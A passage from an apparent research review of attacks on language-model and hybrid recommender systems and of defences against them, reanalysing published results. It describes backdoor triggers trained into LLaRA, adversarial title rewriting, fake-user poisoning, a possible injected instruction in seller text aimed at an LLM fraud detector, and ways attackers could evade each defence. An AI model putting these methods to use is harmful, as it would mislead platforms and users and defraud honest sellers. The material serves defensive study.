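| RecFormer | 0.0742 | 0.0544 | 0.0125 |
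| UniSRec | 0.0511 | 0.0512 | 0.0101 |
| ZESRec | 0.0315 | 0.0283 | 0.0091 |
| MoRec | 0.0281 | 0.0161 | 0.0088 |

The order is the same for all six text attacks in the study on all three datasets, but the size of the gap varies. TextSimu's hit ratio was 3.4 times as high in RecFormer as in MoRec for instruments, but only 1.4 times for office products.

MoRec is SASRec with text encodings in place of ID embeddings. ZESRec also replaces item IDs with encoded descriptions, so it can recommend from catalogues it wasn't trained on. UniSRec passes the text encoding through a small adaptor network, pretrained to produce item vectors useful across different kinds of shop. RecFormer relies on text the most, because its language model reads the words of the user's whole history together.

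None of the four models keeps item IDs, so text is their only information about an item apart from who interacted with it. Their order is therefore weak evidence about what adding IDs would do. Wang and colleagues also don't measure how much emphasis each model places on text, and their main results leave out the hit ratios before the attack. RecFormer is good at ranking items with little or no sales history, so it may have shown these unpopular targets more often even before the attack.

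The study's results suggest another explanation, that RecFormer and UniSRec may be easier to manipulate by any means. When the researchers added fake users to TextSimu, the extra gain was also largest in these two models, even though fake purchases don't change the item's text. On beauty products, adding fake users with the Random method raised the hit ratio by at least 0.025 in each of the two, but by at most 0.013 in ZESRec and MoRec.

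### TALLRec and CoLLM under the same attack

TALLRec and CoLLM are a closer pair because they differ mainly in CoLLM's ID embeddings. Zhang and colleagues attacked both with TextFooler. The last column of the table, calculated from their average propensities, shows how much the attack multiplied the odds of a "Yes" (the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No").

| Data | System | Before | After | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Odds multiplied by |
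|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | TALLRec | 0.040 | 0.109 | 0.069 | 174% | 2.9 |
| Sports | CoLLM | 0.578 | 0.656 | 0.078 | 14% | 1.4 |
| Beauty | TALLRec | 0.057 | 0.172 | 0.116 | 205% | 3.5 |
| Beauty | CoLLM | 0.225 | 0.387 | 0.161 | 72% | 2.2 |
| Toys | TALLRec | 0.555 | 0.710 | 0.155 | 28% | 2.0 |
| Toys | CoLLM | 0.384 | 0.576 | 0.192 | 50% | 2.2 |

The system with IDs was more vulnerable in all three categories when measured by absolute gain. By relative gain, it was more vulnerable on toys but less vulnerable on sports goods and beauty products.

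The starting levels explain much of this. A model of this kind gives "Yes" and "No" a raw score each, $o_{\text{Yes}}$ and $o_{\text{No}}$, and converts them into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{o_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{o_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{o_{\text{No}}}}$$

If a new title widens the gap between the two scores by a small amount δ, the probability $p$ rises by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. On sports goods, that is 0.038δ at TALLRec's starting level and 0.244δ at CoLLM's, more than six times as much for the same δ. CoLLM's gain was only 13% larger, which suggests that its raw scores moved less. Comparing odds adjusts for this effect and gives the same answer as the relative gains about which system moved more in each category. Odds are only a rough guide here, because an average propensity of 0.04 could come from many items near 0.04 or from a few high ones among many near zero.

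On the toys data, both systems started near the middle of the scale, where the same push has nearly the same effect on each. CoLLM, which keeps the IDs, moved more by every measure. If IDs reliably protected against reworded titles, the protection should have been easiest to see here.

However, the attack's stopping rule distorts the comparison, because the search ended once a title had raised propensity by 0.15. For an average sports item, a gain of 0.15 is an increase of about 376% in TALLRec but only 26% in CoLLM, and a search could exceed that only through its last word change. On toys, the average gains were 0.155 and 0.192, so many searches probably stopped because they had reached the threshold. The difference between the two averages may then reflect how far the last word change overshot it, and neither average shows how much a longer search could have raised propensity.

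CoLLM's IDs may also have contributed little to its predictions in this experiment. Both systems were barely better than guessing, and CoLLM's AUC was slightly lower than TALLRec's on sports goods and beauty products and only 0.018 higher on toys. *SAILRec* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two systems when both worked properly, and CoLLM's AUC was 0.792 on Amazon books, against 0.720 for TALLRec, and 0.714 on films, against 0.704. If the ID embeddings carried little useful information in the attacked version of CoLLM, its results can't show how well a hybrid with informative IDs would resist text attacks.

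### Hybrids that barely use their IDs

A hybrid can also have good ID embeddings but make little use of them. Chiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Projection for Mitigating Modality Bias in LLM-Based Sequential Recommendation*, tested this on the hybrid LLaRA. They replaced the embedding of each film in the user's history with that of a random film and left the titles unchanged. LLaRA's accuracy at picking the right film from 20 candidates fell only from 47.4% to 46.8%. Their percentages imply about 95 test cases, so the drop is less than one case per run on average. When they shuffled the titles and kept the embeddings, accuracy fell sharply.

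The likely cause is the small network that converts ID embeddings into vectors the language model can take in. Chiu and colleagues listed each film's ten nearest neighbours before and after the conversion. In LLaRA, on average, only 9% of the neighbours stayed the same, so most of the information about which films attract the same viewers was lost. One of their remedies adds a penalty to training:

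$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{|B|^2}\sum_{i,j \in B}\big(\cos(z_i, z_j) - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)^2$$

Here *B* is a batch of items, $e_i$ is an item's original ID embedding and $z_i$ is the converted one. The penalty is zero when every pair of items is as similar after the conversion as before. It raised the share of surviving neighbours to 59%, and with it in place, shuffling the embeddings reduced accuracy substantially. A second remedy, which trains the converted embeddings to distinguish a user's true next item from a random one, kept only 21% of neighbours but gave higher accuracy, 49.9%.

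These results may help explain why Ning and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack on LLaRA almost always succeeded despite the model's ID embeddings. They don't show that the repaired models would resist a reworded title. A model can start to use its IDs and still rely on titles as much as before. Also, Chiu and colleagues replaced titles at random in users' histories, whereas a seller would choose words for one target item.

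Wu and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes at a given step, in a CoLLM-style model. Attention from the answer position to the ID embeddings was low in the early layers and rose in the middle and later ones. *LLMs as Better Recommenders with Natural Language Collaborative Signals* (2025) visualizes one example from LLaRA, in which the ID vectors also received little attention.

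SAILRec, the system that Wu and colleagues built in response, changes these weights directly. It adds a number *b* to the attention scores of the ID embeddings, negative in early layers and positive in late ones. If the embeddings would otherwise get a share *a* of the attention, their new share is

$$\frac{a\,e^{b}}{1 - a + a\,e^{b}}$$

With *b* = 1.1, a share of 10% becomes about 25%. SAILRec's AUC was 0.839 on books and 0.757 on films, higher than CoLLM's on both.

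Wu and colleagues didn't attack SAILRec, but the same adjustment would allow a much better test than comparing TALLRec with CoLLM. Researchers could train one model at several values of *b* and run the same title search on each version, with an equal number of queries per search instead of stopping at a fixed gain. They would also need to check how much the predictions depend on the IDs at each setting, for example by shuffling the IDs, because more attention to the IDs doesn't always mean they have more influence on the predictions.

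### When the IDs do count

The effect of IDs is easiest to calculate when the two kinds of information stay separate until the end. *Understanding ID-Text Complementarity in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) describes a system that trains an ID model and a text model separately and then combines them. It outperformed the other sequential recommenders in nearly all comparisons. Suppose such a system gives the ID score a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

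$$s = w\,s_{\text{ID}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{text}}$$

A title edit changes only the second term, so with equal weights it shifts the total score half as much as it would in the text model alone.

Suppose an item needs a score of 0.70 to reach a user's list, and a new title raises its text score from 0.62 to 0.72. A text-only system would now list the item. In a hybrid that gives text and ID scores equal weight, an item with an ID score of 0.50 would rise from 0.56 to 0.61 and stay off the list. An item with an ID score of 0.72 would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 and get on. In this example, using IDs keeps the new title from promoting an item with a weak sales record, but not one that was already close to the list.

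The protection is weakest for newly listed items, because an operator can only recommend them by relying on text the seller wrote.

Attacks on real hybrids confirm that IDs don't rule out promotion through content. In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) attacked VBPR and MMGCN, two recommenders that combine ID embeddings with text and image features. On VBPR, they targeted 100 items with at most five interactions each. Small changes to the items' features significantly increased how often they appeared in users' top 50 on all three Amazon datasets. This was a worst-case test, since the attacker knew the model's parameters and altered the encoded features directly. A seller would have to find words and pictures that produce the same encodings. The researchers also changed text and images together, so the result doesn't show the effect of text alone.

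Oh and colleagues, who used actual words in their attacks, attributed one hybrid model's resistance to its heavy reliance on item IDs. How much a hybrid model relies on its IDs probably matters more than whether it has them.

Relying on IDs alone would remove the risk from text but give up the accuracy that content adds. *Beyond Modality Harmony* (2026) measured a similar trade-off with images by shuffling the pictures of up to 30% of items. LayerGCN, which uses only interactions, was unaffected. Yet at every level of shuffling, its Recall@20, the share of relevant items that reach the top 20, was 0.020 to 0.033 below that of OrthoRec, a hybrid designed to filter out misleading image features. The paper warns against treating LayerGCN's steady results as robustness, since the model doesn't use the pictures. Random shuffling is also milder than an attack, and a seller who promotes one item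 may do little damage to average accuracy.

### What the IDs bring back

In the weighted formula, any weight taken from text goes to the ID score, which fake purchases can change. An attacker with both a listing and some fake accounts gains

$$\Delta s = w\,\Delta s_{\text{ID}} + (1-w)\,\Delta s_{\text{text}}$$

In the example above, the obscure item with its new title still scored 0.09 too low to make the list. Raising its ID score from 0.50 to 0.68 with fake purchases would close the gap.

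SAILRec takes its ID embeddings from matrix factorization, so it shares CoLLM's exposure to fake purchases. It freezes these embeddings before training the language model, so this training doesn't correct any embeddings that an attacker has distorted. It is unknown how much of the distortion reaches the final recommendations, because CoLLM's results with fake users were too erratic to show it.

The experiments on LLaRA suggest that better use of IDs could make this problem worse. A fake-user attack often works by making the target item look similar to a popular one. A conversion that keeps only 9% of each item's neighbours would probably lose much of that false similarity, while one trained to preserve similarities would pass it on to the language model along with the genuine ones. Attacking LLaRA with and without the penalty, using the same fake users, would test this.

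Wu and colleagues' SAILRec trains each item's converted ID embedding to match the language model's encoding of the item's title, so that the language model can use the embedding more easily. If an attacker rewords a title and the platform retrains, the new wording could therefore influence the ID part of the prompt as well as the text part. The IDs would then be a less independent check on the item's text.

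Leaving the IDs out doesn't prevent poisoning through purchases either. Zhao and colleagues tested title attacks on a recommender that identifies items by their titles, and fake users made most of those attacks stronger.

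## Which defences work against each kind of attack?

Typos, strange strings and clumsy fake accounts are fairly easy to catch or undo. Plausible words are much harder, whether a seller swaps them into a title or an insider uses one as a hidden trigger. Most defences also do some harm when nobody is attacking, because they change or remove legitimate data.

### Correcting titles

In *Stealthy Attack*, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to correct grammar, spelling and word substitution errors in the titles their attacks had produced, then gave the corrected titles to zero-shot RecFormer. For toys, correcting DeepWordBug's typos cut the average target's exposure rate from 0.01595 to 0.00551, close to the 0.00439 before any attack. Correcting TextFooler's word swaps cut it only from 0.02232 to 0.01867.

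The table shows how much of each attack's gain in exposure the correction removed, calculated from the study's averages.

| Attack | Change to the title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Typos | 94% | 92% | 90% |
| PuncAttack | Punctuation | 86% | 88% | 77% |
| BertAttack | Words that fit the context | 28% | 29% | 24% |
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms | 3% | 35% | 20% |

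A typo is easy to undo because the original word is usually obvious, as with "ePople" and "People". A synonym swap is harder to undo because the new word is spelled correctly. If "Little People" becomes "Little Inhabitants", nothing in the new title shows that it used to say "People". A platform could find these swaps by comparing an edited title with the previous version, which it presumably has on file, but this wouldn't help with new listings.

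Correction barely changed RecFormer's accuracy. With DeepWordBug's typos in the toy titles, NDCG@10 went from 0.02365 to 0.02373. However, Zhang and colleagues describe correcting only the attacked titles. A real platform wouldn't know which titles had been attacked, so it would have to correct all of them, including honest ones with deliberate misspellings, such as Froot Loops. The study doesn't report how often GPT would change an honest title.

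A purely ID-based recommender has no use for this defence.

### Detecting rewritten descriptions

TextSimu, which rewrites an item's whole text to resemble popular products, leaves no spelling errors to correct. Wang and colleagues, who developed the attack, also built a detector for it called RewriteDetection. The detector splits the text into two parts, gives the first part to Gemma-2B and has the model write an ending. It does this *K* times and calculates two scores. The first measures how predictable the real ending is:

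$$S_A = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{n}\frac{|G_n(\hat y_k)\cap G_n(y)|}{|G_n(y)|}$$

Here *y* is the real ending, $\hat y_k$ is the *k*-th generated one, and $G_n$ is the set of all *n*-word sequences in a text. A high score suggests that a language model wrote the listing, since these models tend to continue a text in similar ways each time. The second score measures how much the real ending affects recommendations:

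$$S_R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|R(y)-R(\hat y_k)|}{R_{\text{all}}}$$

where *R* is the number of times the system recommends the item with a given ending, and $R_{\text{all}}$ is the number of recommendations for all items. The detector flags the item if $S_A + \beta S_R$ is above 0.1, where β sets the weight of the second score.

RewriteDetection scored an F1 of 0.93 on beauty products, 0.95 on instruments and 0.96 on office products. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious items that the detector flags). The best alternative, a language model fine-tuned on examples of the attack, scored 0.87 to 0.88.

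The second score probably contributes little unless β is large. An item can appear only once on each list of 50, so it can account for at most 2% of all recommendations. After the TextSimu attack on RecFormer, the target beauty product accounted for about 0.15%. If the first score mostly determines the result, the detector will flag text written by a language model, including text from the many honest sellers who use one.

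F1 also depends on the mix of honest and malicious items in the test. Wang and colleagues describe 50% as random guessing, which suggests an even mix. If so, their results on beauty products imply that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of honest listings. If 1% of the 9,247 beauty products had malicious text, the detector would catch about 86 of the 92 malicious listings but also flag about 460 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged listings would be honest.

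All the malicious text in the test came from TextSimu. A human-written title with three swapped words might well pass, because a language model would be unlikely to predict its wording.

### Removing hidden triggers

Ning and colleagues built P-Scanner to counter BadRec, the attack that trains a model to recommend any item with a secret string in its title. P-Scanner is a language model trained to detect characters, words or sentences that don't belong in a title. The platform removes flagged items from the list of candidates, so the recommender can't choose them, although it still contains the backdoor.

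Since the real trigger is unknown, P-Scanner trains on invented ones. A program takes titles from a Netflix dataset, leaves about a third of them unchanged, and inserts a random token or a string of three to six tokens into the rest. A second language model rewrites these insertions $\bar t_i$ into more natural triggers $\hat t_i$. It trains to minimize

$$\sum_i U(\hat t_i)\,L(\bar t_i, \hat t_i)$$

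where *L* falls as the model becomes more likely to write that trigger, and *U* is 1 if the scanner misjudged the title and −1 if it judged correctly. The second model therefore learns to write triggers that the scanner misses, and the scanner then trains on those.

Ning and colleagues compared P-Scanner with seven other defences. The table gives results for LLaRA on music data, with the trigger at the end of the artist's name. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the model's accuracy when no trigger is present, both in per cent.

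| Defence | Method | Character trigger | Word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99 / 50 | 99 / 51 | 100 / 52 |
| Random deletion | Deletes three characters per title | 75 / 13 | 79 / 13 | 79 / 14 |
| Safety instruction | Warns the recommender in the prompt | 99 / 52 | 99 / 51 | 100 / 50 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Has a language model check whether the result makes sense | 100 / 42 | 100 / 46 | 100 / 49 |
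| ONION | Looks for words that make a title much less probable | 91 / 45 | 79 / 46 | 74 / 42 |
| RPD | Rewords a title and looks for a large change in the result | 97 / 38 | 66 / 34 | 69 / 33 |
| STRIP | Changes the user's history and looks for results that stay the same | 46 / 45 | 56 / 52 | 41 / 49 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites every title | 5 / 30 | 43 / 31 | 38 / 23 |
| P-Scanner | Removes flagged items | 0 / 41 | 52 / 45 | 8 / 45 |

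P-Scanner completely stopped the character trigger U+0D2E. Paraphrasing worked almost as well but cut the recommender's accuracy from 50% to 30%, because it also rewrites the unpoisoned titles that the recommender has learned.

The word trigger, "Ethereal", was the hardest to remove because, unlike "U+0D2E", it could easily be part of a real name. Synonyms are hard to correct for much the same reason. With P-Scanner in place, the word trigger still succeeded in 15% to 52% of tests across the three datasets. In the music test above, paraphrasing stopped more of these attacks than P-Scanner did. STRIP also scored slightly higher than P-Scanner on the study's combined measure of attack success and accuracy (0.717 against 0.711). Training P-Scanner without the second language model raised the attack success rate in this test from 52% to 84%.

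When there were no poisoned items, P-Scanner reduced accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, by up to nine percentage points, although Ning and colleagues write that it preserves accuracy in this case. The scanner probably removed honest items. In the music test with the character trigger, correct answers fell from 61 to 50. Artists' names may be especially hard for a scanner trained on film and television titles, since real acts have names such as "!!!" and "deadmau5". A language model without this training made far more mistakes. On games, using one to look for word and sentence triggers reduced accuracy from 43–47% to 7–12%.

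P-Scanner lowers accuracy across all recommendations but helps only when a trigger is present. Suppose that a share *q* of candidate lists contains a trigger, and that an unprotected model always answers those lists incorrectly. Accuracy on the music data is then 50.4% × (1 − *q*) without P-Scanner and 41.0% with it, so the scanner improves accuracy only if *q* is above 19%. On games, where it removed fewer correct answers, the threshold is about 5%. Preventing fraud also has value beyond accuracy, and a platform could have staff review flagged items before removing them. P-Scanner checks titles in advance, so it doesn't slow down recommendations.

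P-Scanner would not help with the backdoor in LightGCN described earlier, where the trigger is a fake user and not a piece of text.

### Screening out fake users

Language models can also protect recommenders that don't read item text. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LoRec*, use one to defend systems that predict a user's next item. According to the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, LoRec prompts the model to assess how likely each user is to be fraudulent, then gives suspicious users less weight when training the recommender. In a simple form, training minimizes

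$$\sum_u w_u L_u(\theta)$$

where $L_u$ is the loss on user *u*'s history and the weight $w_u$ is close to 1 for trusted users and close to 0 for suspects.

In the earlier shop example, twenty fake buyers raised the similarity between the filter paper and the coffee grinder to 0.40. If each of them counted as a tenth of a buyer, the similarity would be only 2/√(102 × 3), or about 0.11. An honest customer wrongly suspected of being fake would still have some influence on the recommendations, which they would lose if the platform deleted their data.

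*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) protects LightGCN, an ID-based recommender, in two stages. First, two filters that need little compute flag accounts whose activity closely matches another account's and accounts with a high share of unpopular items. Then a small language model reads the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspect's history and labels the user real or fake. The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for missing a fake user than for accusing a real one.

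The tests covered six attacks, with fake users equal in number to 1% of real users. The table gives the average share of fake users each method caught, followed by the share of real users it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS (traces how suspicious behaviour spreads) | 95.0% / 1.59% | 86.4% / 1.67% | 76.9% / 1.77% |
| Two-stage method with untuned Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 92.7% / 0.72% | 86.1% / 0.97% | 91.6% / 2.29% |
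| SemanticShield, 1.5 billion parameters | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

SemanticShield had trained on examples of all six attacks, so its results on two other attacks that it hadn't trained on are better evidence. It still caught 97% to 100% of the fake users from those attacks.

Even a low rate of false positives matters on a large site. With a million real customers, SemanticShield's 0.51% rate would mean wrongly flagging 5,100 people. IndirectAD, the attack that ties the target to a second item, used fake accounts equal to 0.1% of real users, which would be 1,000 accounts on a site that size. SemanticShield would then flag about five real customers for every fake account.

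Li and colleagues report how accurate the recommendations were after the screening, but not how often the system still recommended the target items. The attacks had hardly changed accuracy. On news, the share of users whose top 50 recommendations contained the article they chose was 11.54% without an attack, 11.51% with one and 11.50% after SemanticShield removed the suspected fake users. The study therefore shows that the method finds fake users, but not how much promotion it prevents.

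Both defences act on training data or on how much each user's data counts, so a platform could try them with TALLRec or CoLLM too. But using a language model as a detector creates a new risk for an ID-based system. SemanticShield's prompt contains descriptions that sellers wrote, and a seller could add an instruction to label the user as real. The instruction wouldn't raise the product's score directly, but it might get the product's fake buyers through the check. Language models also make mistakes without any attack. Hou and colleagues warn in their survey that a model cleaning purchase data may hallucinate interactions that don't exist and label them as noise.

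### Cleaning altered histories

CheatAgent misleads P5 by inserting a few well-chosen items into a user's history. The retrieval-augmented purifier, called RETURN, looks for items that don't fit with the rest. Ning and colleagues first count how often each pair of items appears in other users' histories, with a separate count $C_d$ for each distance *d* between the two. For the item $I_i$ at position *i* of a user's history, the program then calculates

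$$A_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\frac{C_{|i-j|}(I_i, I_j)}{\sum_z C_{|i-j|}(I_i, z)}$$

where *z* runs over the whole catalogue. If a history contains a skirt, a tie and a pair of heels, and few other customers combine ties with the other two, the tie gets a low score.

The program deletes suspect items that score zero and replaces other low-scoring items with ones that fit the history better. Because the number of false items is unknown, it makes ten cleaned versions of the history, usually changing three or four items in each. The recommender runs on all ten, and a vote across the results decides the final list.

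The table gives P5's top-ten hit ratio in per cent, with item numbers assigned in sequence or at random.

| | Films, in sequence | Music, in sequence | Taobao shop, in sequence | Films, random | Music, random | Taobao shop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.6 | 6.1 | 17.0 | 15.3 | 2.5 | 18.0 |
| No attack, RETURN | 25.0 | 5.7 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 14.1 |
| CheatAgent | 11.7 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 12.2 |
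| CheatAgent, RETURN | 20.9 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 2.2 | 15.4 |

RETURN recovered about half of the accuracy lost to CheatAgent when films were numbered in sequence, and about four fifths when they were numbered randomly. It also improved TALLRec's results under attack.

RETURN reduced the hit ratio for users with clean histories by nearly a fifth on films numbered in sequence, and by more than a fifth on both versions of the Taobao data (second row of the table), although Ning and colleagues say it has little impact on these users. One of the Taobao results is identical to a figure from a different test in the study, so it may be a copying error. On films numbered in sequence, the gain for attacked users outweighs the loss for everyone else only if attackers have altered more than 38% of histories. With random numbering, the threshold is 16%.

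RETURN also helped less with the kind of false clicks that clickbait might produce. When the researchers inserted random items into music histories, the top-ten hit ratio was 5.9% with or without the defence.

Common defences for chatbots did badly on P5, which identifies items by number. Telling the model to ignore noise left the hit ratio for sequential film recommendation at 10.7%, slightly worse than no defence. Splitting the prompt into different tokens reduced it to 1.6%, because this broke up the item numbers. Removing the three items to which a language model assigned the lowest probability raised it to 19.4%.

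RETURN could hurt honest sellers of new products. A new product has no record of appearing with other items, so RETURN may delete it from its first buyers' histories, and the purchase would then not affect what P5 recommends to those buyers next. RETURN is also slower because of its ten runs, taking 0.86 seconds per recommendation on the music data, compared with 0.30 for deleting items at random and running the model once.

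RETURN looks the easiest of these defences to use with both kinds of recommender. It relies only on which items appear together, so it could also check histories for false clicks before they reach SASRec, but Ning and colleagues tested it only on P5 and TALLRec.

### Attackers who know the defence

The tests of title correction, RewriteDetection, P-Scanner, SemanticShield and RETURN all used attacks that took no account of the defence. Real attackers can read the same papers. Against a corrector *C*, they would search for the title that does best after correction:

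$$\max_{t'}\;\frac{1}{|U'|}\sum_{u\in U'} f\big(u,\,C(t')\big)$$

where *f* is the result for user *u* and *U′* is the sample of users, as in the original search. The program would abandon typos and keep the word swaps, most of which already survive correction.

An attacker could evade RewriteDetection by adding one step to TextSimu's loop, running Gemma-2B on each new description and dropping those that are too predictable. To evade P-Scanner, an insider could train a copy of it on the public Netflix data and choose a trigger that the copy doesn't flag. The trigger would have to be rare in the catalogue but normal in English, as "Ethereal" nearly is. P-Scanner trains against an opponent that generates new triggers, but only until training ends.

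SemanticShield's more basic weakness is that it treats every account that passes its two lightweight filters as genuine. Accounts that differ from one another and contain mostly popular items would never reach the language model. An attacker whose accounts did reach it could use Agent4SR, which invents a consistent personality for each fake user. Li and colleagues didn't test that attack.

Against RETURN, an attacker could register fake accounts that combine the false item with popular ones, so the false item no longer looks out of place. When Ning and colleagues tested RETURN with corrupted records, adding noise equal to 30% of the data, the hit ratio on attacked music histories rose from 3.9% to 4.4%. But random noise isn't aimed at any item. A single fake history with the right pair of items at the right distance could be enough to lift a score above zero.

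*GuardAgent* is a more recent attempt to deal with changing attacks on item text. It stores earlier cases and updates its rules for detecting manipulated listings. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues also call for defences that keep adapting and for common benchmarks to compare them.

A defence can still be useful if attackers can evade it, because evasion usually weakens the attack, as it did for Leg-UP's fake profiles. A test with an informed attacker should therefore measure how much exposure the target item still gains, as well as how often the attack escapes detection.
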